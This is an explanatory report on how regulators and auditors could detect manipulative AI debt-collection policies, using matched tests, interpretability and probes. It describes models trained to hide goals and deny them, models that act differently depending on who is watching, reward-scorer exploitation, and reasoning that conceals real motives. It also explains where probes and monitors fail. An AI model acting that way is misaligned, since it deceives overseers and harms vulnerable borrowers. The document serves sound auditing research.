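Regulators already run matched tests on human staff. For the CFPB's *Matched-Pair Testing in Small Business Lending Markets* (2024), 50 pairs of Black and white testers posed as well-qualified business owners at 50 bank branches. The agencies involved set the sample size and hypotheses in advance and secretly recorded the visits. Bank staff gave the Black testers less encouragement to apply and more often discussed products the testers hadn't asked for, even though these testers had slightly better financial profiles. The CFPB and the Justice Department have also used matched-pair evidence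 to establish discrimination in lending cases.

A regulator could test a subscription service from outside by opening pairs of accounts and giving different reasons for cancelling. It can't test a debt collector so easily, because the collector chooses whom to call and its testers would need debts. New accounts also lack the months of history that a learned policy might use. For a proper test, the regulator would need several things from the company:

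- a working copy of each version of the policy, including the one from before training on payments
- the reward formula, the operator's instructions and any rules that block actions
- the record the system had about each borrower when it acted, with the available actions and their scores
- both sides of the conversations, along with a log of calls and messages
- later information about a sample of borrowers, such as missed rent, new borrowing and complaints

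The first three items would let the regulator rerun decisions with one fact changed. The conversations would show how the system applied pressure. The last item is necessary because a matched test can reveal unequal treatment but not its effect on the borrower. Jiang and colleagues also suggest that platforms require operators to register their assistants' commercial goals, so that an auditor could look up a goal instead of guessing it from the replies.

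US rules cover only part of this list. The CFPB's *§ 1006.100 Record retention* requires a covered collector to keep evidence of compliance or violations until three years after its last collection activity on a debt. It must also keep any call recordings for three years after the call, but it doesn't have to record calls or create records solely to prove compliance. A collector may be able to press distressed borrowers harder without breaking the call limits, so it could argue that it need not keep the scores behind its choices.

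British firms must compare outcomes between groups of customers, but many lack the information to do it well. The FCA's *Delivering good outcomes for customers in vulnerable circumstances* (2025) found that most of the 29 firms it examined closely couldn't show that they monitored vulnerable customers' outcomes effectively. In a wider survey of 725 firms, 79% used complaints data, but only 49% used direct feedback from vulnerable customers and 29% tracked how many people took up extra support. The survey was voluntary, according to the FCA's *Firms' treatment of customers in vulnerable circumstances*, so firms that ignore the issue may have been less likely to answer.

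Complaints are a poor substitute for the missing information, because a borrower who pays with the rent money after a polite call may never complain. Of this information, working copies of the system's old policies are the easiest to lose. If a company overwrites the policy each time the system learns, a regulator who arrives a year later can test how the system treats borrowers now, but not whether training on payments made it harsher.

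## Whether interpretability helps catch manipulative policies

An investigator with a saved copy of a collector's policy can also examine how it makes its choices. *Interpretability* is the study of what happens inside a model. Some policies are short enough to read directly, but a language model has billions of internal weights, and interpreting them takes special tools.

### A weight that stands for distress

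Suppose the store that is owed Dana's $400 collects its own debts, so the federal limits on calling hours don't apply. It uses a *linear bandit*, which predicts the reward of each action by multiplying facts about the borrower by weights and adding up the results. The customers are those of the invented portfolio. Their records contain no field for distress, but they do show whether someone has ever paid within an hour of a late-night message. This is true of 80% of distressed borrowers and 10% of steady ones. With enough data, the bandit would arrive at this rule:

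extra money from pressure = −$1.88 + $3.67 × (1 if the borrower has paid within an hour of a late-night message, otherwise 0)

It would press everyone with the late-night mark, because pressure brings in an average of $1.79 more from them, and send everyone else reminders.

The whole policy is visible, and nothing in it mentions distress. The late-night field also has an innocent explanation, since people who work evenings pay bills at night too. To learn what the weight stands for, someone would have to ask a sample of borrowers about their circumstances. They would find that about 14% of those with the mark are in distress, compared with fewer than 0.5% of the rest.

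Given such a sample, a reviewer can calculate exactly how far a linear policy leans toward pressing distressed people:

gap in average score = w₁(d₁ − s₁) + w₂(d₂ − s₂) + …

Each w is a feature's weight, d is the share of distressed borrowers with that feature, and s is the share of steady borrowers with it. Here the gap is 3.67 × (0.80 − 0.10), or $2.57.

The formula is more useful when the signs of distress are spread over many fields. If there are ten signs, such as small odd payments or messages opened at 3 a.m., and each has a weight of $0.40, a borrower with five scores −$1.88 + $2.00 = $0.12. The bandit therefore presses the borrower, though no single weight would stand out to a reviewer. Decision trees and written rules can hide distress in the same way, for example in a rule to call daily if someone has paid late at night and owes less than $500.

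A readable policy is easy to repair once the reviewer has found the problem. Deleting the late-night field leaves every borrower with a negative score, so the bandit stops pressing them, at least until it learns to use another field that distressed borrowers share.

### Whether people notice mistakes in plain sight

All this assumes that reviewers notice what they are shown. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments that tested this assumption with 3,800 people, who estimated apartment prices with the help of a model. All participants saw the same predictions, but only some saw the model's formula. The formula used either two or eight facts about the apartment.

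One test apartment had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The formula added $350,000 per bathroom, so its prediction was far too high. People who saw the two-fact formula were the best at guessing what the model would predict. But people who saw a formula corrected this mistake less than those who didn't, even though the number that caused the error was on their screens.

This was probably because the formula took up too much of the participants' attention. In the third experiment, people gave their own estimate before they saw the model, and those with a clear model corrected its mistakes better than in the first two experiments. In the fourth, a note pointing out the unusual apartments nearly eliminated the disadvantage. The participants were online workers, and a trained auditor may do better. Still, it would be sensible for auditors to write down how they would treat a borrower before looking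 at what the policy did, and for software to flag odd cases, such as daily calls about a $40 balance.

Newer evidence is mixed. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) cites research in which AI errors misled people when the explanations were too complex or unclear about uncertainty. It also cites an experiment in which causal explanations helped people recognize that the AI was unreliable.

Many models are too complicated to read, so their makers explain them afterward, often by fitting a simpler model that imitates their decisions. The simpler model can be accurate and still give the wrong reason. Suppose a policy presses people who pay late at night, and nearly all of them, but few others, use the store's app. "Uses the app" would then account for almost all of the decisions and sound harmless. An auditor could check this explanation by changing only the app field in some records and rerunning the policy.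 If the policy still presses the same people, the explanation is wrong.

Experts can be misled too. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) describes a study of 457 clinicians diagnosing acute respiratory failure. A biased AI with explanations lowered their accuracy by 9.1 percentage points, and the explanations did not help them notice the bias.

### How a probe works

As a language model processes a conversation, each of its layers turns every word or word fragment into a list of thousands of numbers, called *activations*. A *probe* is a small classifier that reads a property from these numbers. Researchers usually build one like this:

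1. Collect conversations that have the property, such as a lie, and similar ones that don't.
2. Run the model on all of them and save the activations from one layer.
3. Find a weight for each number so that the weighted sum is high for the first group and low for the second.
4. For a new conversation, calculate the sum and convert it to a score between 0 and 1.

The score is 1/(1 + e^(−(w·h + b))), where h is the list of activations, w is the list of weights and b is a constant. For example, if h = (2, −1, 0.5), w = (1, 0.5, −2) and b = 0, then w·h + b = 2 − 0.5 − 1 = 0.5 and the score is about 62%.

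Researchers mostly report a probe's *AUROC*, the chance that it scores a random example with the property above a random one without it. Guessing gives 50%. A probe requires access to the model's internals, so a high AUROC alone doesn't justify using one. Jiang and colleagues trained detectors that could recognize exploitative replies with 79% accuracy from the text alone, so a probe for exploitation would have to beat them.

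### Probes for persuasion and high stakes

*How Do LLMs Persuade?* (Jaipersaud, Krueger and Lubana, 2025) trained probes on a small model, Llama-3.2-3b, with about 100 examples of each class. One probe predicted whether the persuasion had worked, and others predicted the listener's personality and the speaker's tactics. In machine-written conversations, the first probe reached a perfect AUROC, but only at the second-to-last turn, around when the listeners made up their minds. In real conversations between people about donating to charity, it did best near the middle. It also falsely flagged "Have a nice day!" as a sign of success. The personality probes were slightly better than prompted language models at predicting extraversion and worse at predicting conscientiousness and agreeableness.

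The Llama model only read these conversations and wrote none of them, so the probes could classify transcripts but could not show why the persuader chose its words. They also measured successful persuasion rather than manipulation. Dana would presumably score equally high for agreeing to a plan she could afford and for giving in to a threat.

A collector might also use the paper's finding that early in the charity conversations, between turns 3 and 5, low agreeableness or high neuroticism scores identified a large share of the people who would refuse. Jaipersaud and colleagues acknowledge that their findings could help someone target people with particular psychological profiles.

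McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B to recognize high-stakes conversations, in which a lot could go wrong for someone. The probes averaged an AUROC above 91% on unfamiliar data and used about a millionth of the compute that another language model would need to read everything. With the threshold set so that 1% of low-stakes conversations raised a false alarm, the best probe caught 43% of the high-stakes ones, compared with 55% for the best language-model monitor.

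Suppose 2,000 of a lender's 100,000 calls involve serious hardship. A probe with those error rates would flag 860 of them, along with 980 ordinary calls. Like the transcript detectors' flags, these would help a lender choose which calls to review, but the probe would miss more than half of the hardship calls. It would also make some silly mistakes. McKenzie and colleagues' probe rated a harmless question about collecting a food delivery through emergency exit doors as high-stakes because of the word "emergency". Their probe improved when they added as few as 32 labeled examples from the setting where it would be used, and a lender could label that many calls in an afternoon.

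McKenzie and colleagues warn that probes for users' vulnerabilities could also make manipulation easier. For example, a lender might install a probe to send distressed callers to a human. If the probe's score ends up in the borrower's record, the payment optimizer will have data on the borrower's distress, which the store's bandit lacked.

### Probes for lies and hidden goals

Deception probes come closer to showing what a model is trying to do. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, reused a probe-training method from Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) in which a model is given the same unfinished statement twice, once with instructions to be honest and once with instructions to deceive. The probe receives only the activations for the statement, so it can't simply detect the word "deceptive" in the instructions. Goldowsky-Dill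 and colleagues had tested their probes on models that concealed insider trading or deliberately did badly on safety tests. According to *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (2026), the Goldowsky-Dill probe also reacts to honest replies in conversations about deception.

Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) collected 163,016 conversations for a much larger follow-up, *Telling FIBS*. One test used a model that resembles a sales assistant with an operator goal, except that its goal came from training. They trained it to steer enterprise customers toward renting computing power from Bird Labs, a fictional company, and to deny doing so. It behaved normally with free-tier customers. They then asked it about hidden goals, and the probe had to distinguish its lies from honest denials of goals it didn't have.

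| Conversation in which they asked | AUROC | Lies caught, with 2% false alarms |
| --- | --- | --- |
| With an enterprise customer | 99.7% | 94% |
| With a free-tier customer | 75% | 2% |

Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the model may not represent the goal as its own when talking to free-tier customers. A debt-collection model that pressures only distressed borrowers could behave similarly, and an auditor who questioned it in a neutral test chat might find nothing. The auditor would have to question it during a conversation with someone who has just lost a job.

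The probe did less well on some of the other seven models with hidden goals, with an AUROC as low as 63%. A much simpler method compared how likely the model was to answer "yes" or "no" when asked whether it had responded truthfully. This method's median AUROC over the eight models was 91.3%, against 90.8% for the probe, so much of the information was available without looking at activations. *Did you lie?* (2026), which introduced the seven other models, had found probes ineffective on them, so the results also depend a lot on how the probe is built. According to the same paper, earlier test models may never have held the beliefs they were supposedly lying about.

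Interpretability could still help most with detecting hidden goals. Jiang and colleagues' transcript detectors had an AUROC of only 53% at tracing a push to an operator who concealed the goal, or 84% after training on several styles of instruction. But an investigator with access to a model's activations can usually get the operator's instructions too, and read them directly. Probes are more useful for goals that a model picked up in training and nobody wrote down.

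Hollinsworth and colleagues' probes also miss a great deal of manipulation, because they detect statements that the model represents as false and are not designed to detect true statements that mislead. For example, the airline assistant didn't need to lie when it recommended the smaller voucher.

False alarms could be a problem in debt collection, where almost every conversation can sound harmful. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) found that probes for harmful requests flagged 29–42% of harmless prompts that sounded harmful. A threshold chosen on one set of prompts didn't work on another, so a lender would have to choose one using its own calls.

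### What a model represents and what it uses

When a debtor says that her employer has cut her hours, any model that can reply sensibly will represent that fact somewhere in its activations. A probe for financial hardship will probably detect it whether the model is about to offer a payment pause or mention a lawsuit. Detecting it shows that the model has registered what she said, but not whether the model will use it to manipulate her.

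Many different probes can predict a property equally well, and their success doesn't show which of the patterns they read, if any, the model uses (*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, 2026). Later layers may ignore the property altogether, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) note in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field. For example, in *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), a probe was tested on questions that a model had answered wrongly. It could read the right answer from the model's final layer 74% of the time, when guessing would have been right about 2% of the time.

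Researchers have to change something inside a model to find out what information it uses. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) studied a probe for true and false statements by breaking the model's activations into thousands of simpler features and removing some of them. Removing features that mattered to both the probe and the model's behavior changed up to 27% of the answers, compared with 6% for features that mattered only to the probe and 1% for random features. Bajwa and Poesio likewise found that the best direction in activation space for detecting deception or high stakes was not the best for changing the model's behavior, though the pattern reversed for sycophancy.

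For a collector built on a language model, an auditor could compare activations from matched pairs of borrowers, one distressed and one not, and take the average difference as the "distress" direction. The auditor would then remove that direction while the model replies to distressed borrowers. If warnings about court fall from 15% of replies to 10%, and removing a random direction of the same size leaves them at 15%, the model was probably using distress to decide whom to warn.

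Removing the model's own estimate of distress could reveal targeting based on a clue that nobody thought to vary in a matched-record test, because it might work whichever clue the estimate came from. It could also go wrong, because the removed direction may carry other information, such as how politely the borrower writes, and the model may represent distress in more than one way.

### Searching a whole model

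An auditor often doesn't know which property to look for. In a 2025 exercise at Anthropic, Marks and colleagues trained a model with a hidden goal of exploiting flaws in the system that scored its answers, and had four teams investigate it. The three teams that could examine the model's internals and training data found the goal, while the fourth, which could only talk to the model, did not. This is a good argument for giving auditors full access, but a weaker one for interpretability, since the training data alone could reveal a lot.

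*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) replaced the human teams with an AI investigator so that the researchers could repeat the exercise many times. They built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviors, and trained them not to confess. The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, chatted with each model and then made ten guesses at its hidden behavior, succeeding if any guess was right.

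| What the investigator had besides ordinary chat | Success rate |
| --- | --- |
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Many varied texts for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| Many conversations in which the model writes the user's messages | 53.2% |
| Many replies whose first words the investigator's tool chose | 51.6% |
| Activations altered to make the model more honest | 22.3% |

The three best tools don't look inside the model. Tools that do raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the models easiest to audit, but lowered it by almost 4 points on those trained most strongly not to confess. The honesty tool did badly partly because it made models report faults they didn't have, which the investigator then wasted time on. In other cases the tool turned up good evidence that the investigator failed to interpret, so a better investigator might get more from the same tools.

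Two of the behaviors are close to what a subscription business might end up with. In one, the model secretly tried to make users emotionally attached. The investigator reliably found this through ordinary chat because the model did it with everybody. In the other, the model gave Anthropic researchers only positive feedback and behaved normally with others. Ordinary chat rarely exposed this, and none of the tools that examine the model's internals helped. Having the model write the user's side of the conversation did help. It produced users who said they worked at Anthropic, so the investigator knew whom to impersonate. The success rate rose to 15 of 16 runs on one model with this behavior and 14 of 16 on another.

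An auditor could use the same method on a debt collector's model. If the borrowers the model invents keep mentioning lost jobs and sick children, the auditor has some idea of which borrowers to simulate. This pattern wouldn't prove manipulation, because real borrowers mention these things too.

Sheshadri and colleagues caution that they put the behaviors into their models deliberately, which may have made them easier to find than behaviors that develop gradually. A collector's policy changes a little with each batch of payments, so manipulative behavior could develop gradually in it.

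### What written reasoning adds

Many language models write out their reasoning before they reply, and a monitor can read it without special tools. Occasionally, an investigator can find what they are looking for stated outright. But in its reasoning, the chatbot trained by Williams and colleagues presented encouraging drug use as concern for the user, and other models leave out the real reasons for their replies.

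In *Making LLMs Say What They Think*, Hong, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) gave three small models questions with a misleading hint, such as a remark that an expert favored a particular wrong answer. When the hint drove the answer, two of the models acknowledged it in only 23–29% of cases. The third rarely followed the hints. Hong and colleagues then used probes to reward reasoning that matched what was happening inside the model. With the best method for each model and task, the match improved by an average of 25.5%.

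Training can also make manipulation harder to detect in a model's written reasoning. If a company penalizes its collection model whenever that reasoning mentions taking advantage of a frightened borrower, the model can avoid the penalty by treating the borrower better or by no longer writing the thought down. Only the first option reduces the payments it collects. Hollinsworth and colleagues point to numerous cases in which training accidentally put this kind of pressure on the reasoning of leading models.

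### When there is no aim to find

Everything so far assumes that a manipulative policy contains evidence of manipulation. A critic could reply that manipulation lies partly in what happens to the person. The store's bandit has a weight of $3.67 on a field about late-night payments. It doesn't model Dana's mind or aim to frighten her. If a lender used the same policy on people who have money to spare and pay at night because they work evenings, it would do far less damage. The policy would be identical in both cases, so its contents could not explain the difference.

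The main point of this objection is right, and it fits Akbulut and colleagues' finding that manipulative tactics are a poor predictor of persuasion. An auditor who finds such tactics, or an intention to use them, still has to determine how the tactics affected people.

Interpretability can show which facts a policy responds to, which outcome data alone can't do. Suppose a lender's logs show that distressed borrowers get six calls a week and other borrowers get three. One policy might produce this pattern by making extra calls to everyone who has missed two payments, and another by making extra calls to everyone who has made a payment late at night. If these are mostly the same people, the logs will look alike. But the second policy will keep making extra calls to such a borrower even after they have caught up on every missed payment, and the lender would have to change a different part of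 the policy to fix this.

Matched records can also separate the two policies if the tester thinks to vary late-night payments. With a readable policy, the tester can find what to vary in the list of weights. With a language model, a probe may be a less reliable way to find it. Bajwa and Poesio describe a dashboard, built by Chen and colleagues in 2024, that used probes to display a chatbot's internal estimates of its user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status. Users could change an estimate and see how the chatbot's treatment of them changed, which helped them expose biased behavior.

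A policy can respond to distress without exploiting borrowers. For example, the late-night field could trigger an offer to pause payments. The auditor still has to check what the policy does with the information and how borrowers fare.

These experiments used apartment prices, medical diagnoses, test conversations and models with planted goals. None examined a policy that a lender or subscription company was using on its customers. A useful next step would be to train a debt-collection model on simulated payments from a population in which 2% of people are easy to frighten. One group of auditors would get only transcripts, a second would get a working copy of the model to test with matched records, and a third would get both a working copy and the model's activations. If the third group found the targeting of easily frightened people no more often than the second, regulators could focus on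 getting working copies. Many lenders couldn't supply activations anyway, because companies that rent a closed model over the internet don't receive them.
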